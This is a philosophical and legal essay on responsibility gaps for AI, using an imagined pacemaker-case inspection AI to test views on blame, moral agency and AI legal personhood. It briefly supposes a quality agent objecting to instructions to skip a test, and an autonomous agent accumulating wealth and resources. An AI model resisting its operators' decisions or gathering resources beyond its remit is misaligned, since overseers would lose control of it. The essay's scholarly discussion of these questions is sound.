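Sparrow blames the programmers if they were negligent, but otherwise gives them two defences. They may have warned the military that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes over the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that its programmers neither encouraged nor foresaw. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

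The commanding officer seems a better candidate. Artillery shells sometimes land off target, and an officer who orders the guns to fire accepts that risk and is responsible for the resulting deaths. Sparrow agrees that the same may be true of an autonomous weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon really chose its own targets, the officer's orders would not determine what it did, and Sparrow thinks that at some point it would become unfair to blame the officer. He also thinks that nobody could meaningfully punish the machine, so he finds no one left to hold responsible. Since a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias assumed that society would not give up its learning machines, but Sparrow thinks armies should give up these weapons.

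The supplier's inspection AI is much more like artillery. It has no aims of its own, and people decided what counts as a defect and where to set the threshold. By Sparrow's reasoning, a vendor that discloses a 1% miss rate transfers the risk to the supplier, and the supplier accepts it by using the AI on its production line. He said much the same about the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007.

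### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow both write mainly about blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that this focus is too narrow and distinguishes four gaps, of which Matthias described only the first. The table gives an example of each from the supplier's case.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Harm occurs, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse | The manager who approved the new polish did not know that reflections upset the AI, and the engineer who knew never heard about the polish |
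| Moral accountability | People cannot explain to one another what they did and why | The device maker asks why the AI passed a crack that is obvious in the picture, and the validating engineer can offer only a score |
| Public accountability | A public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens | A regulator accepts test results for a model that the vendor keeps secret, and later cannot tell patients why it was satisfied |
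| Active responsibility | People are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to fulfil it | The vendor's developers work on raising the accuracy score and never ask what a missed crack does to a patient |

A factory could close one of these gaps and leave the others open. For example, the supplier may clearly be to blame for a miss caused by drift if it had no retest rule, even though nobody can explain why the new reflections hid the cracks. Perfect explanations of every verdict would not help if nobody thought that monitoring the model was their job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore distrust purely technical or purely legal solutions, and prefer to design the whole organisation for what they call meaningful human control.

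They also point out that the problem of many hands could produce culpability gaps long before machines could learn. AI adds opacity, which makes it easier for everyone involved to excuse themselves.

### What the supplier could foresee

Matthias's second step is most convincing for machines that learn in use. The supplier's AI is a locked model that doesn't learn in use, so it should give the same picture the same score every time. Its engineers still can't predict a single miss, because they can't tell from the model's internal numbers which cracks it will miss, and they don't know what pictures the camera will take next month.

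The yearly total is quite predictable. If the AI misses 1% of 1,000 cracked cases, and the misses are independent, the chance of a year without a single escape is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. In about 19 years out of 20, between 4 and 16 cracked cases will get through. The supplier could hardly have guessed that one particular case was cracked, since that is true of only about 1 in 100,000 of the cases that pass, but it could be practically certain that some would be. (This assumes that the 1% measured at validation holds for cracks from the production line.)

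Matthias anticipated this reply and dismissed it in a footnote. He grants that makers can predict statistically how their machines behave, but says that a statistic does not guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. This requires too much foresight, because people are often responsible for risks without knowing when or whether the harm will come. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concludes that people who knowingly take a risk can be responsible for the result even if they can no longer control it. It gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure and did not know it was coming, but knew about the risk and chose to drive. Matthias's first step is therefore true only if control over the earlier decision counts as control. If it does,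 the supplier had control when it chose the threshold.

Another of Matthias's examples is much closer to the inspection AI than the elevator is. It is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies, meant for places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias says it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew the system's limits beforehand, and that society has accepted the risk for the sake of the benefits. This excuse is reasonable, but it differs from the one he gives for the elevator, whose makers could not have known about the wait. The cancer system's makers knew there would be false alarms and had good reason to allow them.

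An expected miss can be excused only if the risk was reasonable, as with a false alarm from the cancer system. Patients can challenge a claim that the risk was reasonable in a way they could not challenge real ignorance.

In a drift miss, the supplier really did not know that the AI had started missing more cracks. Matthias argues that as machines adapt to their surroundings, control passes from the programmer to the environment. In his elevator example, the environment is a building full of people the manufacturer has never met, but the supplier's AI runs in the supplier's own factory, and the supplier changed the polish itself. Matthias's argument applies only when prediction is impossible in principle, and here the supplier would very likely have found the problem by putting ten cracked cases with the new finish through the station. An AI that misses 30% of cracks would miss at least one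 of the ten about 97% of the time. At the old 1% rate, the same test would give a false alarm roughly one time in ten.

The fourth step is also weaker in this case, because the supplier could go back to human inspectors. If the AI misses fewer cracks than they do, going back would harm more patients, which is a good reason to keep the AI. But keeping it is a decision that somebody can explain and defend.

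### When everyone took reasonable care

Suppose the supplier had validated the AI on a wide variety of cracks, chosen a sensible limit, retested after every process change and run known cracked cases through the station each month. About ten expected misses a year would remain. An unnoticed change could also let through up to 25 cracked cases before the next monthly check. These would be drift misses, but the supplier would have considered that risk when it decided to check monthly rather than weekly. If monthly checks were reasonable, nobody would be to blame for these misses either.

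Blame is harder to assign when nobody had imagined that kind of failure. For example, a new batch of titanium might crack in an unfamiliar way, and the AI might classify the cracks as harmless scratches while still catching all the known cracked cases. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when the consequences are unforeseeable. If the supplier could be blamed just for knowing in a general way that its AI might meet new defects, hardly anyone could use a machine blamelessly, because everyone who uses one knows that it might fail in some unknown way.

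This kind of escape meets half of Da Silva's definition of a gap, since nobody qualifies for blame. The other half is the strong intuition that somebody ought to bear more responsibility than anyone does. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, suggest one source for the intuition: people used to do these tasks and were responsible for them, but have now handed them to technology that can't be held responsible. If a careless inspector had passed the cracked case, the patient would have had someone to blame. But careful inspectors also miss cracks, through no fault of their own. If the AI replaces a larger number of careless misses with a smaller number of blameless ones, patients are safer, even though some of those harmed will have nobody to blame.

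Another source may be that the companies profit from the AI while the patient suffers from its mistakes. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* (2025) proposes that when nobody seems responsible, responsibility should go mainly to people who had control at an earlier stage and expected to benefit personally. In the pacemaker case, that would mean the owners of the supplier and perhaps of the device maker, but not the line inspector. This seems a fair way to share the cost but a less convincing way to assign blame, because making money from a reasonable risk is not a fault.

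Gaps may be more common with AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users, developers and deployers are each hard to blame because none of them has complete control over an agent. But Matthias's first step requires only enough control, and few people have complete control over anything. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further, with an impossibility theorem about governing groups of people and AI agents. The ideas behind its axioms come from the philosophical debate, so philosophers who reject Matthias's premises may dispute the axioms too. Both papers are about more complex systems than the supplier's AI, which can only pass or reject a part. It can injure a patient in only a few ways, and a careful engineer could list most of them in advance.

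### Philosophers who deny the gap

People who deny the gap exists usually argue that ordinary ideas about blame already cover harm done through things nobody can fully predict. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, holds that moral responsibility is flexible enough to take in new technology. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that the harm such machines do is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the main question is whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable. Their view handles both kinds of escape well. An expected miss is blameless if the 1% limit was acceptable, and a drift miss is the fault of whoever should have kept the AI within that limit.

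Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed gap comes down to the problem of many hands and questions about how groups act. That fits the drift miss but not an expected miss, which can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a gap with two others, one for difficulty in identifying who is to blame and one for misaligned control. A supplier that threw away its inspection images might have the first problem, and a supplier that depended on a model only the vendor could adjust might have the second.

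Lang and colleagues respond to such denials by arguing that the gap exists. In their main example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He defers to the AI and doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. Without the AI, he would have judged the tumour correctly.

Lang and colleagues consider a reply based on quality control in factories, which has long used acceptable quality limits to set the largest number of defective goods allowed in a sample. The FDA regulates such limits for surgical gloves, for example. If an accepted standard allows 2.5% of diagnoses to be wrong, an AI that is right 97.5% of the time meets it, and on this view nobody has done wrong when it makes a mistake. Lang and colleagues object that the reply depends on the assumption that meeting the standard is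 morally good enough.

They are right that an industry's use of a standard doesn't justify it. An industry may have adopted a lax limit because it was cheap, and the supplier could not defend ten dangerous pacemaker cases just by saying that everyone allows 1%. But the objection doesn't apply to someone who has separate reasons for thinking the limit is right, such as what a stricter one would cost and how many patients it would save.

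Others, such as the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, deny the gap by tracing responsibility back to whoever decided to use the machine. Lang and colleagues answer that causing harm isn't enough for blame, and that many people usually contributed to the harm. They add that the radiologist had to weigh the AI's judgement against his own, rather than simply hand over a decision he had already made, and that trusting the more accurate judgement was sensible. Likewise, tracing an expected miss will lead to the people who approved the threshold, but someone still has to show that they approved the wrong threshold.

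### Whether a gap would be bad

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) argues that people who worry about these gaps must explain how a machine's autonomy takes responsibility away from people, and why that would be bad. He thinks the most persuasive worry is that people who escape blame have no reason to prevent harm. But on his view, a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, so people are still to blame for carelessness and still have a reason to take care.

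Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that anyone who accepts that responsibility gaps exist must also accept that they are a problem. The word "gap" implies that something we value is missing, just as "calamity" implies that somebody has suffered. This argument is thin because, even if a gap is bad by definition, the definition doesn't establish how bad it is or what we should give up to avoid it.

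Champagne has a stronger argument about robots that really make their own decisions. Their makers could not foresee and limit what the robots do in the way Königs wants engineers to, so it would make little sense to call the makers careless when something goes wrong. But Champagne says that only autonomy close to free will creates responsibility gaps, and that nobody has yet built such a robot. If he is right, the supplier's AI creates no gap in his sense, and his argument gives no reason to worry about an expected miss.

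Königs faces a more practical difficulty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly excuse themselves have less incentive to make things safe. Königs can answer that careless people have no valid excuse, but this deters them only if others can tell who was careless, which requires good records.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also doubts that a gap would be a moral disaster. Blame helps to prevent harm and shows respect for victims, but there are other ways to do both. A programmer may be able to correct a fault without anyone being punished for it, and a funeral honours the dead whether or not there is a culprit. In the supplier's case, retraining the AI on the cracks it missed would probably do more for the next patient than punishing someone, though it would do little for the patient who has already been hurt.

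Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option means losing something important, and whoever decides has to live with that loss. Handing such choices to a machine could spare people some of that burden, as long as nobody then insists on finding a person to blame.

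This could make sense for a hospital that has to choose which of two patients gets the last bed, but it suits the supplier much less. Choosing between escapes and wasted cases may be hard, but the engineers, not the AI, make that choice when they set the threshold. If they then said that the AI had decided to pass ten cracked cases a year, they would be using a machine to carry out a decision they had already made and claiming a clean conscience, which Lang and colleagues, borrowing a term from other philosophers, call agency laundering.

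### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Even if nobody is to blame, somebody could choose to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposed that someone of sufficiently high standing write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever military robots do. Kiener (2022) examined whether people could also take on responsibility at will after the harm has happened, and Lang and colleagues build on his answer. They point out that people sometimes say "it was my fault" to settle a matter when they don't believe they were at fault, or when nobody can tell who was.

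Lang and colleagues want hospitals and developers to divide responsibility for errors made by opaque medical AI. Hospitals and their staff would explain to patients the AI's role in a decision and respond to those harmed. Developers would try to anticipate where errors will occur and prevent them from recurring. In their example, the radiologist would tell the patient that he had relied on a tool that rarely makes mistakes, that this had caused grave harm, and that he was sorry. The hospital might help with the costs, and the developers would use the error to improve the model.

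Lang and colleagues use the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation" to argue that blameless people should still take responsibility. The idea applies when an act is especially admirable and failing to do it is wrong but not blameworthy. They argue that failing to take responsibility is wrong partly because the hospital and the developers knew the AI was opaque and would sometimes make mistakes, and chose it anyway.

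Giving that reason comes close to abandoning the claim that there is a gap. Knowingly choosing a risk made the driver with epilepsy responsible, without any special act of taking responsibility. Lang and colleagues could reply that the radiologist was right to trust the AI, while the driver was wrong to drive. Their proposal seems best read as saying that nobody is to blame when a justified risk causes harm, but the people who took the risk still owe something to whoever it hurt.

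Lang and colleagues leave open whether the proposal works outside medicine, though they think it might work in other organisations with a clear structure. A case supplier has a clear structure, but its staff will never meet the patient. The device maker would have to do most of the explaining, using information from the supplier and the vendor, while those two worked on detecting future cracks.

People in a factory might also be pressured into taking responsibility. A manager could press the line inspector to "own" a missed defect that the inspector could not have caught. Lang and colleagues insist that nobody should carry all of the responsibility. The blank check also offers some protection because it has to come from someone of high standing, and a chief executive is harder to pressure than an inspector.

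Kiener has since argued in *AI and Responsibility* that people owe an answer whether or not they volunteer. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who takes every care but kills a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. In Kiener's view, people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. The driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, and sometimes an apology.

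Most philosophers do not recognise this as a form of moral responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident shows nothing about his judgement. Even if Kiener is right, his view doesn't give us anyone to blame, since people who took proper care can avoid blame by showing that they did. It does explain why telling an injured patient that "nobody was at fault" sounds inadequate.

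Kiener concludes that AI makes too many people responsible rather than too few. If an automated inspection misses a leaking case, as it is expected to do sometimes, the supplier, the validating engineer and the device maker could all owe the patient an explanation, since each had a duty to guard against leaking cases and each helped put that case into use. Someone would still have to decide which of them should write to the patient.

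## Whether an AI can be a moral agent or a legal person

If nobody at the supplier, the vendor or the device maker deserves blame for a cracked case, the only candidate left is the AI that passed it. Blaming a camera and a classifier seems absurd, but blaming some of the other software that a factory could run in 2026 seems less so. Suppose the supplier also uses a quality agent, a program built on the same kind of language model as a chatbot. The agent plans its own steps and uses other software to carry them out. It reads the inspection records, drafts reports on defective batches, books retests and answers auditors' questions. When the quality manager asks why it closed a report, it gives reasons in good English.

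A moral agent can do right or wrong, and on most accounts others can praise or blame it for what it does. A legal person can hold rights and owe duties. A company is a legal person even though hardly anyone thinks it has feelings, so an AI might be a legal person without meeting every philosopher's conditions for moral agency.

### Agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set the bar low. They look for three properties:

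- interactivity, meaning that the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state
- autonomy, meaning that it can change its state without a stimulus
- adaptability, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes

A system with these properties is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil, even if it has no free will, feelings or mental states.

The inspection AI is interactive because the station diverts a part or lets it pass in response to a photograph. But it does nothing until a photograph arrives, and because it is a locked model, its rules for turning a picture into a score never change in use. The quality agent is a stronger candidate because it can start a job by itself when a deadline approaches, although somebody set up the clock that triggers it. It also keeps notes that change how it handles the next report, though its underlying network is as fixed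 as the classifier's.

Floridi and Sanders add that the answer depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which features of the system an observer chooses to describe. The two networks alone do not adapt, but the inspection system does if the observer counts the vendor's occasional retraining as part of it. This flexibility is useful for analysing software, but it would be a strange basis for blame, because an investigator could make the system blameworthy or blameless by redrawing its boundary.

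They define good and evil in a similar way. An observer sets a threshold, and the agent is good if all its actions respect it and evil if any violates it. If the threshold is that no cracked case may pass, even an excellent inspection system would count as evil almost every year, and so would a careful human inspector.

The result is less harsh than it sounds, because Floridi and Sanders separate agency from responsibility. Véliz (2021) explains in *Moral zombies* that, in their view, an agent is morally accountable for a harm if it is the source of the harm, but is responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. Véliz rejects this separation. In her view, calling something a moral agent just means saying that it is responsible for its moral actions.

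Even if Floridi and Sanders are right, their theory does not identify anyone for an injured patient to blame. Under it, an engineer can judge an inspection AI unacceptable and switch it off without proving anything about anyone's state of mind, but engineers could already do the same with faulty equipment such as a leaking valve.

*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) describes a finer scale proposed by the philosopher James Moor. The lowest level covers things that merely affect people for good or ill, such as a watch that makes its wearer punctual. The next level covers "implicit" ethical agents, which have moral limits built in. One example is a cash machine that won't pay out more than the account holds. "Explicit" ethical agents rank higher because they can reason about moral conflicts, and "full" ethical agents, at the top, also have consciousness and free will.

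The inspection AI is at most an implicit agent, and only if its engineers set the threshold with patients in mind. The quality agent is harder to classify because it can describe the conflict between shipping a batch on time and retesting it, and recommend the retest, which looks like explicit moral reasoning. Czyszczoń thinks most current AI is still implicit, because its good behaviour comes from safety constraints that people built in. Véliz denies that there is a category between implicit and full agents, because she thinks only a sentient being could recognise moral problems and respond to them adequately.

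### Intentions of its own

Johnson, in *Computer systems*, argued in 2006 that computers meet most of the usual conditions for moral agency but lack an essential one. She takes five conditions from standard theories of action:

1. The agent has mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. It does something outwardly.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The event has an effect on the world.
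5. The effect falls on someone who can benefit or suffer from it.

Both of the supplier's systems can meet the last four. When the inspection AI passes a cracked case, a low score inside the computer keeps the diverter still, so the case moves on and eventually a patient is hurt.

Johnson thinks computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states and, even if they had some, would have no intending to act. She illustrates intending to act with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires. Both think a woman named Mary is about to do something reprehensible and both want her to stop, but only John picks up a gun and shoots. Johnson attributes the difference to John's freedom.

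A language-model agent can appear to choose freely. Such models usually generate words partly at random, so one copy might close a report while another, with the same instructions and records, sends it to the quality manager. But a random draw is not a choice, and Johnson says we cannot know whether a computer's indeterminacy resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally.

But that reply supports only the conclusion that we can't tell. Johnson's stronger conclusion, that computers can never be moral agents, needs a further argument, and she admits that the human freedom she relies on is "somewhat mysterious". Philosophers who think people can be responsible even if their choices have ordinary physical causes will not accept that such freedom is necessary.

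Johnson is more convincing about what computers are, if not moral agents. She describes a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded under a child's weight. She therefore attributes the act to the designer, the user and the device together. She takes the same view of a program that learns better ways to break into computers. The people who wrote and launched it may no longer know exactly how it works, but Johnson thinks this means only that they took a risk.

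In the pacemaker case, the vendor is the designer and the supplier is the user. Johnson would call the inspection AI a moral entity because people built a tolerance for missed cracks into it and put it where a missed crack could hurt someone. On this account, the AI is not neutral, but it never acts alone. The account fits the inspection AI very well, and it also fits the quality agent as long as the supplier chose its tasks and can take them away.

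### Feelings and punishment

Véliz thinks algorithms cannot be moral agents because they lack feeling. She compares them to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like humans but have no experiences, and argues that such creatures could not be moral agents either. In her view, something that has never felt pain cannot understand why causing it is wrong, and so cannot avoid causing it for that reason. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, because it cannot understand the ache in the person's arms.

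Véliz also proposes a more practical sign that algorithms are not moral agents: people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. This was a fair description of most software in 2021 and still fits the inspection AI, but it fits the quality agent much less well. If the quality manager writes that a retest can't wait because the polish has changed, the agent may well bring the retest forward, and it may object if someone later tells it to skip the test. Véliz could answer that the manager's words are just another input and that the outcome doesn't matter to the agent. She may be right, but then her argument depends entirely on whether the agent feels anything, because its behaviour no longer settles whether it is a moral agent.

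The evidence on whether AI systems are conscious is thin. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that emotion-like structures inside its own model influence what the model does, but cautioned that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

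It is also unclear whether sentience is the key requirement for moral agency. Véliz cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack remorse and sympathy, as evidence that intelligence alone does not make someone a moral agent. But psychopaths can feel pain. If they are not moral agents, then feeling pain is not enough either, and caring about other people's pain is what matters. This fits poorly with her remark that a sense of pleasure and pain is enough to act as a competent moral agent.

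*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues for a related condition, that a responsible agent must be able to be affected by blame. A responsible person is someone whom others may rightly reproach or punish, and reproach is pointless if it cannot affect its target. Being affected is not enough, since a dog may suffer from a scolding but is not to blame for knocking over a vase. The chapter calls it absurd to hold today's machines responsible, but does not rule out that this could change. It describes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's cells one by one with microchips that send the same signals. If the person would still feel pain at the end, a machine might feel pain too.

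Retraining the inspection AI on the cracks it missed repairs it rather than punishing it. Véliz calls punishing robots "mere staging". Adding a stern note to the quality agent's instructions might make it more careful about closing reports, but this too seems closer to adjusting a tool than to punishing a wrongdoer. If the supplier deleted the agent, the vendor could install an identical copy the next morning, and it would be hard to say what anyone had lost.

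Punishment also deters, and deterrence may not require feelings. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues that an agent with its own goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these could influence it even if it felt no fear. The inspection AI has no goals, so a fine could not influence it in this way. The supplier sets the quality agent's goals and pays for its computers, so a fine would mainly give the supplier a reason to change the agent's instructions. The article acknowledges that researchers still have to find out when legal incentives would change an AI system's behaviour.

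### The comparison with companies

People already hold some non-human agents responsible. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) starts with the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. List would have held the company itself responsible, as well as any individuals at fault.

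List counts something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. Well-organised companies qualify, and List describes them as AI systems that run on people rather than electronics. To be fit to bear responsibility, an agent must also be able to judge whether its options are right or wrong and respond to that judgement, have access to the information it needs, and control which option it takes. A company can meet the first of these conditions by setting up a compliance department or an ethics committee. List uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's term "conversable" for agents that others can challenge with moral reasons and that can give reasons in reply. He does not require consciousness, because he thinks it matters for whether an AI could have moral rights, not for whether it could be responsible.

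List treats simple factory robots as tools, and the inspection AI belongs in the same category. It cannot consider whether passing a case would be wrong, and its only information about the case comes from the picture.

The quality agent might meet the first condition, because it can explain that releasing an untested batch could injure patients, and it can decline to draft the release. Whether this amounts to moral judgement is less clear, since a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the decision. List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to fit such systems with an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder. An investigator could use it to compare the agent's explanation with a record of what the agent had done.

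The supplier largely determines whether the agent meets the other two conditions. The agent has no information about a new polish if nobody gives it the polishing records, and it controls very little if it only drafts documents for the quality manager to sign. The supplier could bring it closer to meeting List's conditions by giving it more records and more authority. That would be a perverse way to reduce the managers' share of the blame, and List doesn't want to allow it. He holds that nobody should escape responsibility just because "the algorithm did it", and that people remain responsible for what they do as operators, owners, regulators or designers.

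Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that companies are the wrong model for AI because the two differ too much. One important difference is that a company is made up of people, who can understand a complaint addressed to it and may fear for their jobs when a court fines it. List accepts that a company's ability to respond to reasons may come from its members, but says the source of an agent's ability doesn't matter. This reply is fair in principle, but an AI would still have to show that it has the ability without human members to supply it, and the example of companies can't show that any AI does.

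List also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or a legal representative has taken that responsibility over. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability for owners or operators. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality. The supplier's example supports this objection, because a weld classifier capable of moral judgment would be very hard to build, and running known cracked cases through the station every month would probably protect more patients.

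### Persons, agents and tools in law

Courts can decide who pays without settling whether an AI is a moral agent. A legal person can own property, make contracts, owe money, and sue or be sued. Legislatures can give this status to things that nobody considers moral agents, and have done so for practical reasons. For example, List points out that a university needs to own buildings and employ staff to teach. He calls such rights "derivative" because they exist for the sake of the people the university serves.

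Lawyers use "agent" differently from philosophers. In law, an agent acts on behalf of somebody else, the principal, and its actions can bind the principal. If a supplier's purchasing manager orders titanium, the supplier has to pay for it.

| Legal status | Can it own money and owe debts? | Whom can an injured patient sue? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal person | Yes | That person | The supplier |
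| Agent acting for a principal | Yes, if the agent is a person in its own right | The principal, and often the agent too | The quality manager |
| Tool | No | Whoever made or used it | The inspection AI |

US law has traditionally treated software that orders titanium for a manufacturer as a tool, although it looks like an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The distinction makes little difference for contracts, since the manufacturer has to pay for the titanium either way.

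Whether an AI counts as an agent or a tool can affect an injured patient's claim. Vicarious liability covers careless employees but not tools, so if a tool made the mistake, a patient who has to prove negligence must find a person who was careless. List reports a suggestion from one of his reviewers that would remove this difference. Courts judge negligence by comparing what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, so they could judge an AI's conduct in the same way and hold its user liable if it fell short. The AI would not need moral understanding or money of its own. If the quality agent closed a report that any competent clerk would have passed to a manager, the supplier would be liable as if a clerk had closed it.

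This would work less well for the inspection AI, because a reasonable human inspector also misses some cracks, and a court could not easily determine which ones a reasonable classifier would have caught.

### Electronic persons

In 2017 the European Parliament considered going further. The report List quotes recommended that the European Commission explore a special legal status for robots "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Supporters said this would put robots on a par with companies and allow each robot to have its own insurance. Critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey thought manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines.

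Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, had been making a similar point for years. According to Czyszczoń, she warned in 2010 that treating machines as agents could shift the blame from their designers to the machines' supposed autonomy. In 2017 she and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, objected to electronic personality on legal grounds. They argued that people could avoid liability for harm by having an electronic person held liable instead, and that victims might have no effective way to make it pay.

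List replies that a company's legal personality does not absolve its directors and employees, and that an AI's would not absolve the people behind it either. He is right about people who did something wrong themselves, but the objection is largely about money. Shareholders usually risk only what they put into a company, so if the company can't pay its debts, the people it has injured are not fully compensated. An electronic person with little money could limit the supplier's losses in the same way, unless the law kept the supplier liable as well, in which case the patient would sue the supplier directly.

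The Commission never proposed the new status. In October 2020 Parliament abandoned the idea, saying in a resolution on AI liability that it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality.

### US states that rule it out

Some American state legislatures have banned AI personhood in advance. AI Frontiers counts 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022, and four where the bills have become law. The table covers ten of the 12 states.

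| State | Position by September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Law since 2026 |
| Oklahoma | The House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it had not become law |
| Ohio | Bill in a House committee, not law |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington, Wisconsin | Bills introduced, not law |

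AI was a minor concern in the first of these laws. Idaho's also covers environmental entities, inanimate objects and animals, and AI Frontiers attributes it mainly to opposition to environmentalism and animal rights. A Washington State legislator proposed a ban three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. The Regulatory Review notes that this bill lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. The challenge to Utah's law comes from an animal-rights group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, which argues that the law violates the separation of powers.

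Newer bills are mainly about AI. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and prevent them from marrying, owning property, managing a company or bearing liability. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* lists three committee hearings, at which the Alliance for Secure AI spoke for the bill and the trade association TechNet spoke against it.

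The liability provisions of Ohio's bill matter more to a patient than the ban on marriage. The owner or user who directed or employed an AI system would be responsible for any harm it caused. Read literally, this would make the case supplier responsible for every escape, however careful it had been. But under another section, poor supervision "may constitute negligence", which would add little if owners were liable regardless of fault. A court would have to decide how the two sections fit together. Developers and manufacturers could also be liable for defects, and describing a system as "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability.

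The bill also addresses a way of avoiding liability that does not depend on AI personhood. A firm could put its inspection AI in a subsidiary with almost no money and leave patients to sue the subsidiary. Under the bill, a patient could hold the parent company liable by showing that someone had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying for damage, that someone had used the corporate structure to deflect liability, or that the parent had directly controlled decisions about the AI while hiding behind the structure. Proving any of these could be expensive, but the provisions are a more direct response than a ban on AI personhood to the danger that Bryson and her colleagues described.

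The bans change little at present because AI systems already had no legal rights or duties. According to AI Frontiers, they mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws or bills expires or provides for a scientific review, and suggests that legislators should have to renew them, perhaps after ten years. It accepts that companies should not be able to shift liability onto their software.

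Legislators could achieve that aim without addressing consciousness, because a law making the supplier pay for damage caused by its AI would work equally well whether or not the AI had feelings. Declaring that no AI is conscious would not strengthen the patient's claim, and the declaration may turn out to be false.

### What a patient could collect

The best argument for limited personhood applies to agents much more independent than the supplier's. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, cited in AI Frontiers, argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could be useful because the legal system could then hold them accountable. An agent might, for example, sell inspection services to fifty factories, rent its own computers and keep its earnings, while the company that built it has closed. If it harmed a patient, there might be no careless human to sue,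 but the agent would have money. Allowing a court to order the agent to pay would help the patient, and the threat of losing its money or computers might make the agent more careful.

Such an agent could have a very limited status, with the power to make contracts and hold property but no right to vote or marry. But AI Frontiers warns that a powerful system could use even these powers to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense, and says that today's language models probably should not have legal personality. List judges the status by whether it would promote the interests of people and other beings who matter for their own sake, and he suspects that it would not while AI systems have only limited autonomy. A simpler solution is to forbid anyone to launch such an agent unless a person or company agrees to answer for it.

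The supplier's inspection AI is unlike that agent. It owns nothing, so if a patient sued it and won, nobody would have to pay the judgment.

The law could require the supplier to give the AI money. Suppose the AI earned 10 cents for each case it inspected, and a court awarded $300,000 to each injured patient. At a million cases a year, the AI would earn $100,000 and need three years to compensate one patient. If all ten misses expected in a year each injured a patient, it would owe $3 million, or 30 years' wages. Raising the wage to $3 a case would cover the ten injuries, but the supplier would then just be setting aside money for compensation under the AI's name.

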